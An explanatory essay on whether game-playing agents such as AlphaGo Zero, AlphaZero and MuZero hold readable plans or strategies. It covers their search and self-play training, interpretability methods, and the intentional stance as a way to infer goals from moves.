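# Can the learned plans of AlphaGo Zero and similar agents be read as coherent strategies?

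## What are these agents, and what would it mean to read a strategy in them?

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, an AI company in London, presented it in October 2017 as a successor to AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Unlike AlphaGo, which first trained on the games of human experts, AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves, and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. Related programs have since learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and video games in much the same way.

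People who study these agents' games often find the play purposeful. Chess grandmasters, for instance, credited DeepMind's later program AlphaZero with an attacking style and a deep grasp of position. Its designers supplied the rules, a neural network, a search algorithm and a training procedure, but no style of play. Whatever strategy the program has came from training, and researchers disagree about how much of it a person can recover.

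### Go and the ladder

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. Stones never move, and a stone leaves the board only if the opponent fills every empty point next to it. These points are called liberties, and connected stones of one colour share them. In a sequence called a ladder, Black plays next to a white stone so that it has one liberty left. White extends to escape, which gives the chain two liberties, Black takes one of them away, and White has to extend again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board, sometimes for 50 moves or more, until White reaches the edge and loses the whole chain. But if another white stone stands close to the path, the chain can escape, and Black is left with scattered stones that White can attack two at a time. Whether Black's first move in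 a ladder is good therefore depends on a stone that may be on the far side of the board.

### How the agents choose a move

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes one network that takes in the stones on the board and their recent history and gives two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move. The value estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

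*Learning to Play*, Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, traces the combination of look-ahead and a score for positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same design. The classical method tried every move, since a harmless-looking move can begin a strong attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced to computer games in 2006, deliberately leaves some moves out. In AlphaGo Zero, it grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows one path down the tree, using a formula that favours moves with a high policy probability or good results so far, and the network then evaluates the new position at the end of the path. After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds in the training games, the program chooses a move based on how often the simulations went through each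 one.

During training, the program uses this search to play both sides of a game, which is called self-play. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's choices and its value comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. The procedure trains the network to produce good move probabilities and good forecasts of the winner, without any explicit target for strategy.

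### The family

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applies nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to chess, shogi and Go. Both agents receive the rules and use them during search to work out which position follows each move.

MuZero also learns the model it uses for search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns the board into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and computes the next hidden state. The third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state, so the search can run without consulting a real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero's level at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record for average scores on 57 Atari video games. Its search is harder to read, though, because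 training requires the hidden states to predict policy, value and reward but puts no other constraint on what they mean. The moves along a line in MuZero's tree are ordinary moves, but the hidden states between them need not correspond to any position that a person could set up.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so researchers outside the company use open programs that follow the published method. Leela Zero, by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, copies AlphaGo Zero almost exactly; its training ended in 2021. Leela Chess Zero applies the method to chess, using computing power from volunteers. Its developers have since moved away from the original design. In 2022 they switched to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and most of the newer networks train on data from earlier self-play runs. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu first released in 2019, is now a common training tool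 for strong human players. Its network receives hand-designed inputs in addition to the positions of the stones, including information about ladders, and it also predicts the final score and which player will own each part of the board.

The last members of the family face no opponent and use no tree search. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent on Sokoban, one with neither a model of the puzzle nor a search procedure. Its network carries an internal state from one step to the next and runs several rounds of computation on that state before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of test levels on ten-by-ten grids with four boxes. It also solved considerably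 more levels when given extra computing time before its first move, which is roughly what one would expect if it used that time to work something out.

### Policy, plan and strategy

In a Go position where White has a weak group on the right side and Black is to move, the policy might give 40% probability to a move that blocks the group's way into the centre, but this describes only one position. A plan covers a series of moves, such as blocking the group, letting it run along the side, building a wall of black stones during the chase, and then using the wall to claim the centre. This counts as the agent's own plan only if the later moves are present somewhere in the agent, as a sequence or a tree, and influence the move it makes now. A strategy, such as "chase weak groups to gain territory elsewhere, and don't insist on capturing them", is more general. It describes an aim and a way to pursue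 it, and an observer could use it to forecast Black's play in a different game.

Every agent in the family has a policy by construction. Those with a tree search also compute later moves explicitly, and the path through the most visited moves, called the principal variation, is the obvious candidate for a plan. Only experiments can settle whether a network contains a plan of its own when the search is switched off. A strategy can be a true description of an agent even if nothing stored in the agent resembles that description.

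Guez and colleagues draw a related distinction between planning as a mechanism (explicit look-ahead with a model) and planning as an effect (foresight in what the agent does). They define planning by its effect. Their evidence is that the agent copes with new levels, learns from fairly little data and benefits from more thinking time. To defend this definition, they imagine a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly and ask whether a definition of planning should exclude it. That is a fair point if we are interested in performance, but it helps less with reading a plan, because an agent could show foresight without containing any sequence of future moves for a person to read.

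### Where to look, and what counts as a reading

An observer can look for a strategy in the moves played, in the search tree, or in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it turns a board position into its outputs.

An agent's moves are the easiest evidence to get. Silver and colleagues used them to describe how AlphaGo Zero developed. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had a sense of territory and of which groups can survive, and by 70 hours it played a balanced game with several simultaneous fights. It learned ladders, which are among the first things human players learn, much later than other Go concepts. The team also trained a second network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it, so the team infers that AlphaGo Zero may have a strategy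 different in kind from human play. This seems plausible, but it leaves open what the strategy is.

The search tree contains much more than the chosen move, including the alternatives the program considered and the replies it expected. It also directly determines the move, because the program chooses by visit count. But each tree starts from a single position, and nothing in it is labeled with terms such as "attack" or "sacrifice".

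Activations are the hardest to interpret, and model-free agents offer nothing else to study besides their moves. AlphaGo Zero also uses search, so its network's activations explain only part of how it plays. Silver and colleagues rated the program at 5,185 Elo after 40 days of training. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Without search, the same network played its most probable move and reached 3,055, a little below the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. A complete account of the network would therefore explain a much weaker player than the full program.

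Wherever a proposed reading comes from, four tests show what it is worth.

1. It should predict choices in new positions. Almost any story can fit games that its author has already seen, and even on fresh positions it has to do better than cheap guesses such as "plays near the last move".
2. It should describe something that causes the choice. An explanation that passes is faithful: it reports what in fact produced the move, where an unfaithful one gives only a plausible reason. (Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes aims to a system wherever doing so predicts it well, might do without this test.)
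3. It should hold over many moves. A reading that expires after one exchange describes a tactic.
4. A person should be able to understand it, well enough to apply it without running the program.

A reading of an agent's play can predict its moves, describe their cause or be understandable to a person without doing all three. Suppose someone notices that KataGo's network favours ladders that work and avoids ladders that fail, and concludes that the network has learned to trace the zigzag to the edge of the board. That reading could predict moves in new positions very well, but this wouldn't show that the network traces ladders, because it receives information about ladders as an input and may simply be using that. An exact copy of the network and the search contains everything that produces the moves, but no person can understand it. "It plays to win" is easy to understand and holds for the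 whole game, but it rules out hardly any moves.

### Methods for looking inside the network

Testing for causes is hard in a network because researchers have to work with long lists of numbers. They have four main tools, and the ladder can illustrate each.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the position, such as whether a ladder works, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it, and a probe that is too powerful may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

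Activation patching uses two inputs, such as two Go boards that are identical except that one has a white stone that breaks a ladder. Researchers run the network on the board where the ladder works, but replace some of its activations with those from the other board. If the policy then no longer favors the ladder, its choice depends on information in those activations.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see what depends on it. If the network then gets worse at ladders and little else, the component probably matters for ladders in particular. If the network gets worse at everything, the ablation may just have damaged it generally.

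In steering, researchers add a direction to the agent's activations, such as one that a probe associates with working ladders, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If the agent then starts a ladder that a white stone plainly breaks, that is good evidence that the direction affects its choice of move. Adding too much of the direction can produce activations that never occur in real play, and the resulting moves are then poor evidence of how the agent normally chooses.

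These experiments usually test one position at a time. To find out whether a reading holds over many moves, researchers have to repeat the measurement throughout a game, as the opponent's replies change what the agent must plan for.

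## How does self-play build long-range play out of single moves?

AlphaGo Zero chooses one move at a time. After the opponent replies, it searches again from the new position, and nothing commits it to the line of play it preferred on its previous turn. Yet a stone it places in the opening may only matter a hundred moves later. The program can account for such late consequences through its search and training, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2017.

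### One simulation

The search tree consists of positions connected by moves. For each legal move $a$ in a position $s$, the program stores four numbers. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, $W(s,a)$ is the sum of the values those simulations returned, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average, $W/N$. The prior $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network's policy assigned to the move when the search added $s$ to the tree.

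A simulation starts at the current position and works its way down. In each position it takes the move with the highest $Q + U$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum runs over all legal moves $b$ in the position, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. $Q$ is the search's estimate of a move's value, based on its visits so far. $U$ is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior or few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it. The prior therefore has the most influence on the choice of move at first, and $Q$ matters more as the visits add up.

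When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program rotates or reflects the board at random and passes it to the network. The network's policy supplies the priors for the new position's moves, and each move's visit count, total value and average value start at zero. The program then passes the network's value for the position, $v$, back up the path. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count, adds $v$ to the total and updates the average. The sign of $v$ flips at each level, because a position that is good for Black is equally bad for White. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning.

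The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol also judged new positions by playing quick, rough games from there to the end. AlphaGo Zero doesn't do this, so unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, anything beyond the edge of the search tree can affect the search only through the network's outputs.

Averaging also differs from the rule used in older programs. Plaat contrasts it with minimax, the classical rule, which gives a move the value it has after the opponent's best reply. Suppose that Black considers a move to which White has ten replies. Nine of them leave Black at 0.8 and one leaves Black at −0.9. Minimax immediately values the move at −0.9, while an average over one visit to each reply is 0.63, which is far too high. Later simulations go mostly to White's strong reply, because the same formula chooses White's moves from White's point of view. Once 90 of 100 visits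 have gone to that reply, the average is down to −0.73. The search corrects the mistake only if it has enough simulations left.

### Ten simulations by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The policy gives them priors of 0.7 and 0.3, but B is the better move. Every simulation through A returns 0.1, and every simulation through B returns 0.4, though in a real search these values would change as the tree grew. In this example, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, an unvisited move has $Q = 0$, and the first tie goes to the move with the higher prior.

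| Simulation | $Q+U$ for A | $Q+U$ for B | Move taken | Visits to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 | A | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | B | 3, 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 | B | 3, 2 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.62 | B | 3, 3 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.58 | B | 3, 4 |
| 8 | 0.563 | 0.559 | A | 4, 4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.57 | B | 4, 5 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | B | 4, 6 |

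The first three simulations follow the prior. By the fourth, B's bonus has grown enough to get it a visit, and the search finds that B is worth more than the prior suggested. After ten simulations A has four visits and B has six, so the search assigns probability 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. With 1,600 simulations and the same numbers, A would get only about 90 visits.

### How the network learns from the search

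The program turns visit counts into probabilities with the formula

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much chance there is in the choice. For the first 30 moves of a training game $\tau$ is 1, and the program would play A in four games out of ten. This gives the training a variety of positions. Afterwards $\tau$ is close to zero, and the program plays the most visited move.

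When the game ends, the program stores each position together with the search probabilities $\pi$ and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the network's value and the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's policy, $p$, equals the search probabilities. In the example, this term is 0.87 for the old policy of 0.7 and 0.3, and would fall to 0.67 if the network learned to output 0.4 and 0.6. The last term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

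Suppose the network learns this target exactly and the search runs again from the same position. With priors of 0.4 and 0.6, ten simulations now give A two visits and B eight. After another round of training, all ten go to B. The probability of the better move has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 1, although no single search raised it by more than 0.3.

The same feedback could make the program permanently neglect a good move that early searches happened to undervalue. During self-play, the program replaces a quarter of each prior at the current position with random noise, so every move has some chance of being searched.

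Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between measuring how good a policy is and improving it. In their first run, which lasted three days, the program played 4.9 million games and trained on the most recent 500,000 at any point. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it began generating the self-play games in its place only if it won more than 55%. Each iteration produced 25,000 games, so the run had roughly 200 iterations.

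### Three routes from a late consequence to an early move

Within a single search, the values of later positions update the value of the present move, but only if the tree reaches those positions. If a Black move on the right side leads eight moves later to a position that the network rates highly for Black, the backup raises the average value of every Black move on the way there.

Training then copies the results of the search into the network. A move that needed hundreds of simulations to stand out now starts the next search with a high prior, so the search can use those simulations to look further ahead. With 1,600 simulations, a search could cover each of 250 legal moves and about five replies to it if the policy spread its probability evenly. If the policy narrowed every position down to two moves, the search could cover every resulting line nine moves deep.

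The result of the game reaches even further, because it labels every position from the first move to the last. If positions with a strong wall facing the centre tend to end in wins, the network's value for such positions goes up, even though no search followed the wall's influence to the end of the game. The label is crude, because a good opening move by Black gets −1 if Black later blunders and loses, and so does the blunder. Only an average over many games can separate the two. Some labels are also wrong, because the program resigns games that look lost, but the team set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of these games could still have been won.

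MuZero can learn from a value target that doesn't require the game's final result. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes a version whose target combines the rewards of the next few steps with the value that the search computed at the step after them. Information about the distant future then has to travel back in stages, as each search's value enters the target for a position a few steps earlier.

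### How far the information travels in each round

We can calculate how these routes combine in an artificial puzzle. Black makes ten choices in a row, each between two moves, and White's replies are all forced. One mistake loses the game, but the loss becomes visible only at the end. The untrained network gives each move a probability of one half and every unfinished position a value of 0. We assume that each search covers exactly two of Black's choices, that self-play visits every position in the puzzle, and that the network learns everything the searches settle and nothing else.

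In the first round, only searches that start with one or two choices left can reach the end and find the winning moves. Training then teaches the network the correct values for these positions. In the second round, a search that starts with four choices left reaches positions with two left, where the network now gives the right value, so the search finds the correct move without reaching the end of the game. After the third round the agent plays the last six choices correctly, and after the fifth it plays all ten, though each search still covers only two. In general, $k$ rounds of a search that covers $d$ choices produce correct play over the last $kd$ choices.

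This leaves out the result of the game, which labels the first choice from the very first round. A wrong first move never wins. How often a right one wins depends on how many of the later choices the agent has learned, since it makes the others at random:

| Rounds completed | Final choices played correctly | Wins after a correct first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 512 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 128 |
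| 2 | 4 | 1 in 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 10 | all |

Before training, game results contain almost no usable information about the first move. They become informative as later play improves, and a network that used them would learn more than two choices per round.

Real training is also slower than the puzzle in some ways. Searches miss things, networks learn imperfectly and can forget, and self-play doesn't visit every position. With random moves in the puzzle, only one game in 256 would reach the last two choices without a mistake, so the agent would rarely get to practise them. A ladder is a long forced sequence of this kind, which may be part of why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, though Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation.

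### No place for a named plan

No component described so far is designed to store a subgoal. The tree holds four numbers for each move. The network outputs 362 move probabilities (one for each intersection and one for passing) and a single value. The training data consist of positions, search probabilities and results. If Black chases a weak group to build a wall, these records contain high visit counts for the moves and high values for positions with a wall, but no entry for the goal of building one.

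Little carries over from one move to the next. The program keeps the part of the search tree below the moves actually played, including its visit counts, and discards the rest. The network also receives the last eight board positions, because the rules forbid some repetitions and a single position doesn't show whether one has occurred. If new simulations favour a different line, the program switches to it without penalty.

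Hierarchical reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning behaviour at several time scales, instead lets the agent choose actions that last for many moves. A common form, the option, has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. A Go program might have an option for enclosing a group, which could start when an enemy group is weak, choose moves that surround it, and stop when it dies or escapes. A higher-level policy would choose among such options. An observer could check in the program which option was running at any moment, and so see where one multi-move action ended and the next began. The strategy might still not be readable, since an agent that learns its own options may learn ones for which people have no name.

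We have no such starting point with AlphaGo Zero. Plans or subgoals could still form inside the network, because the loss constrains only the network's outputs.

### What the search contributes

A second, larger version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network about twice as deep as the first, trained on 29 million games. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, which gives a first measure of how much the network and the search each contribute. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

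The network itself learned a good deal. Without any look-ahead, it came within 90 Elo points of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which used search and 176 graphics processors. The network learned to choose moves from earlier searches, so the gap between its strength with and without search shows only what one more search adds during play.

In the video game Ms. Pacman, this gap did not close as training copied more search results into the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one MuZero network with 50 simulations per search and tested it at various stages with different numbers of simulations, including none. Play with search stayed clearly ahead of play without it throughout the training. As the network learns from the search results, the search improves too, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts this mutual improvement among the main lessons of MuZero.

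Hamrick and colleagues measured the separate effects of search in MuZero by training variants of it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and Go on a nine-by-nine board. They scored the variants on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for full MuZero. A variant that used its model to look only one step ahead for its training targets, and chose moves without search, had a median score of 46.7%. Adding a full search only to compute the targets raised the median to 68.5%. Using the full search only to choose moves during training, so that the agent learned from better games, raised it from 46.7% to 66.7%. The second gain fits the puzzle above, where an agent that plays badly rarely reaches the positions it needs to learn about.

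Search at test time made a large difference in only two of the eight tasks: Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, and Go. In most of the tasks, then, training had already moved most of the benefit of search into the network. The team also found that searching only two steps deep during training gave surprisingly good results, even in Go. This fits the idealised calculation, in which short searches can add up over many rounds. However, I would not assume that the result also holds for AlphaGo Zero.

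Their Go agent won 72% of its games against a program of strong amateur level, playing on a small board with 150 simulations per move. Fights on a full-size board are much longer.

The search depends on the network in turn. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compares searches that use the policy's priors with searches that treat all moves as equally likely. With MuZero's learned model, the search without priors failed completely in the video game Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. The learned model becomes less accurate for behaviour unlike that in its training data, and the policy steers the search away from such behaviour. AlphaGo Zero doesn't have this weakness, because it computes positions from the actual rules. But its value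 estimates come from a network and could also be poor in positions that self-play seldom reaches.

These abilities can be studied more closely in a smaller game such as four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 36 squares and the first to line up four wins. In *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on a version of this game. With training, the agents evaluated positions more accurately and planned further ahead, much as earlier work had found for people. Both changes made the agents play better, but improvements in the policy, which provides the first guesses about which moves to consider, contributed most.

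Agents that play strongly in this way can still miss forced wins. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, trained agents on four-in-a-row and gave them 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. The eight best agents were all rated above the best human player in the comparison, but the agents missed the forced win in 45% of the puzzles. Sometimes they blocked the opponent when they should have built their own threats. When the team added features from a model of human play, such as two pieces in a row, accuracy improved by 13%.

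The training signal may explain part of this. A win in five moves and a win in fifteen both get the label +1, so training doesn't penalize an agent for blocking first and winning later, even though doing so fails the puzzle. The agents were also small by AlphaGo Zero's standards, with 100 self-play games per iteration instead of 25,000, and larger ones might well do better.

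## Can a strategy be inferred from the moves alone?

A four-in-a-row agent that blocks its opponent when it could force a win may have missed the win, or it may have found the win but had no incentive to win sooner. The move looks the same in both cases. Anyone who infers a strategy from an agent's games has this problem, and most descriptions of AlphaGo Zero's strategy are based on its games.

### What AlphaGo Zero played during training

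Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players have refined over generations, first appeared in self-play. They also recorded which corner sequence the program played most often at different stages of its three-day run. At 10 hours, it was a weak corner move. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner on the point three lines in from both edges. Professionals also play this joseki, but the program later preferred a variation that was new to them.

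The team's sample games show a similar development on the whole board. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero plays greedily to capture stones. After 70 hours, it plays a game with a complicated ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone, and White wins by half a point.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, which suggests that it did not acquire Go knowledge in the order people teach it. A teacher can state the rule in a sentence (follow the zigzag and see what it runs into), but AlphaGo Zero had no teacher. Silver and colleagues write that it eventually "understood" ladders, but their evidence is how it played, which does not show whether it traces the zigzag or recognises arrangements of stones that tend to go badly.

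The joseki counts have the same limitation. They show that the program's habits changed, but not why it stopped favoring the older 3-3 sequence. It may have found a strong reply for the opponent, or the new variation may have scored slightly better in its searches.

The team's comparison with human play looks more like a test of strategy. The network they trained on human games picked the move actually played in 54.3% of positions from professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network managed 49.0%, and the larger version that trained for 40 days reached 51.3%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better forecasts of who won the professional games, but the paper's own figures show the reverse, with an error of 0.207 against 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero.)

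Fewer mistakes would explain these numbers as well as the different kind of strategy the team suggested. A player who had exactly the same aims as professionals but made fewer mistakes would also choose different moves wherever the professionals went wrong.

### Professionals look for a story

Strong players had tried to make sense of such play before DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. In May 2017 the company released 55 games that an older AlphaGo had played against itself. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* collected some reactions. Shi Yue, a top Chinese player, said the games were how he imagined Go being played far in the future. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Western player, had been making weekly videos about the games, and found it hard to "attach stories" to the moves. The openings baffled people most often. Redmond's partial explanation was that human knowledge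 is most useful at the sides and corners, and AlphaGo has less of that bias, so its moves in the centre are harder to follow.

He suspected that people might still handle a few heavily studied joseki better than the program. He couldn't check this, because both copies of AlphaGo avoided those sequences. We can learn little from self-play games about what an agent would do in positions it avoids.

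Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, copied AlphaGo when he opened a game against it by placing a stone on a 3-3 point, a move that DeepMind's *AlphaGo's next move* describes as rare among people but common in AlphaGo's play. Other professionals tried AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion in tournaments, but according to Nextgov they had no consistent success with it, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up. Inferring a strategy from the move would have meant working out the follow-up too.

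### Good moves look bad if we assume the wrong aim

AlphaGo won that game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explained at the press conference that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). An observer who assumes that a Go program tries to win by as much as it can would wrongly conclude from the margin that the two were nearly equal. Andy Okun, who covered the event for the American Go Association, reports that professionals there had noticed AlphaGo's tendency to play slowly when ahead.

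AlphaGo Zero, whose training labels record only who won, has the same aim. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains why rewarding the margin instead would weaken its play. Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 95 times in 100 and otherwise loses by half a point, while a gamble wins by 30.5 points 40 times in 100 and otherwise loses by 10.5. The average margin is 0.45 points for the safe move and 5.9 for the gamble, so a program that maximised the average margin would choose the gamble and lose most of its games.

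A later paper on the same project, *SAI* (2019), measured how much difference the aim makes. A strong Leela Zero network played 200 games against a weak opponent and won them all. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 of these games and 20 that SAI had won while aiming for high scores. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points, and SAI's was 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's.

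Even if we know that the program plays to win, a slack move has two possible explanations. The program may give up points to make the win safer, as VentureBeat's headline suggests. Or every move may look like a win, so the program has no reason to prefer a larger one. Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, helps separate these explanations because it has no points. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes a position in which an AlphaZero agent can finish the game quickly, but its search values every available move above 0.99. In such positions the agent often takes a longer route. This can't make the win safer, since the quick win is already certain.

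This is unsurprising given the search formula. When all moves have nearly the same average value $Q$, the exploration bonus $U$ strongly influences which moves the search visits, and $U$ depends on the network's prior. The slack move may then reflect little more than that prior. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) reports that such moves occasionally lose the advantage and change the result.

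A wrong assumption about how the agent views its opponent can mislead in the same way. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) includes a chess position in which AlphaZero forces a draw. A person would have played on without risk and hoped for the opponent to make a mistake.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is one of several ways to predict what a system will do. We can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. We can take the design stance and rely on what its makers built it to do, as when we push down a toaster's lever and expect toast. Or we can take the intentional stance and treat the system as a rational agent. We then work out what it should want and believe, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs.

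Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that Lee Sedol had no practical way to predict AlphaGo's moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. Bridewell adds that words such as "understand" can make an explanation seem more informative than it is, and that nothing in AlphaGo's structure corresponds to a belief, a desire or an intention. He is right about the parts that the designers wrote, but training may have produced something like such states inside the network.

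Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues. Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two kinds of description equal odds. They then apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all candidate goals, and $M_d$ is the same probability averaged over all candidate devices. A description scores higher when it makes the actual behaviour more probable. Vague descriptions score poorly because they spread their probability over many behaviours that didn't happen.

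Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A candidate device chooses its direction based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. A candidate agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The approximate odds below follow from the likelihoods they report.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
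|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another; goals may change | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path; goals may not change | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |

The triangle that takes a long detour still counts as an agent, so the method can tolerate poor play. The last two rows are a bigger problem for inferring aims from behaviour alone, because the path is identical in both and the verdict depends on whether the observer allows the agent to change goals. The method penalises each change of goal, since otherwise an observer could explain almost any path by adding enough changes.

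Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network as a system that invites the intentional stance even without search. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. But the one-line description is hard to turn into predictions. On the grid, each goal made definite predictions because the researchers could compute the best route to every balloon, but nobody can compute the best moves in Go. An observer needs another strong Go program to find out what "it wants to win" predicts in a given position, and even then learns nothing about how the agent goes about winning.

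### From prediction to strategy

We can now state the argument that would take us from an agent's moves to its strategy.

1. A description of the agent's aims, and of its ways of pursuing them, predicts its moves in new positions better than cheap guesses do.
2. No other description that is equally simple predicts the moves as well.
3. A system has a strategy if the best simple description of its behaviour ascribes that strategy to it.
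4. Therefore, the agent has the strategy.

The first premise is empirical, and there is little evidence for it in AlphaGo Zero's case. Silver and colleagues described games after the fact and did not report testing their descriptions on new positions. The choice of test positions also matters, because a description that works in ordinary games may fail in the unusual positions that opponents have used to beat KataGo.

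**Rival strategies.** The second premise requires us to compare explanations that fit the same games. Suppose we collect 12 endgame positions in which the program is well ahead and can choose between a small, safe move and a larger, slightly riskier one. It plays the small move in nine of them. A program that plays for safety would choose the small move with probability 0.9, one that plays for points would choose it with probability 0.1, and one that is indifferent between winning moves would choose it with probability 0.5.

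The 12 positions favour safety over points by about 530,000 to 1, but they favour safety over indifference by only 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Another thousand positions in which all three strategies lead to the same move wouldn't change these odds. To distinguish safety from indifference, we need positions in which the larger move is also the safer one. In those positions, an agent following the safety strategy would play the larger move nine times in ten, and an indifferent agent would play it half the time.

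Some rival explanations will survive any such test. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for every deterministic pattern of behaviour there is a combination of goal and beliefs for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In their construction, the system believes that it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. Many other combinations usually fit too, and they can differ greatly. McGregor and colleagues note that this is a challenge for tests like the one by Orseau and colleagues, because being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish a special class of systems.

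The best reply is that the trivial goal explains nothing. Its description is as long as the full record of the behaviour, so a method that favours simple descriptions will reject it. McGregor and colleagues agree that such attributions are unlikely to be useful, but their theory gives no way to rank the alternatives. The second premise therefore depends heavily on what counts as simple. A Go professional can state a strategy such as "use the wall to attack" in one sentence, but someone who has to define a wall and an attack might need pages.

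We can test the third premise by imagining a table that lists AlphaGo Zero's move for every situation it could face. Nobody could build this table, since there are about $10^{172}$ ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and gaps, but it would play the same games as AlphaGo Zero. Any description that predicts AlphaGo Zero's moves would predict the table's moves equally well, so if the argument is right, both have the same strategy.

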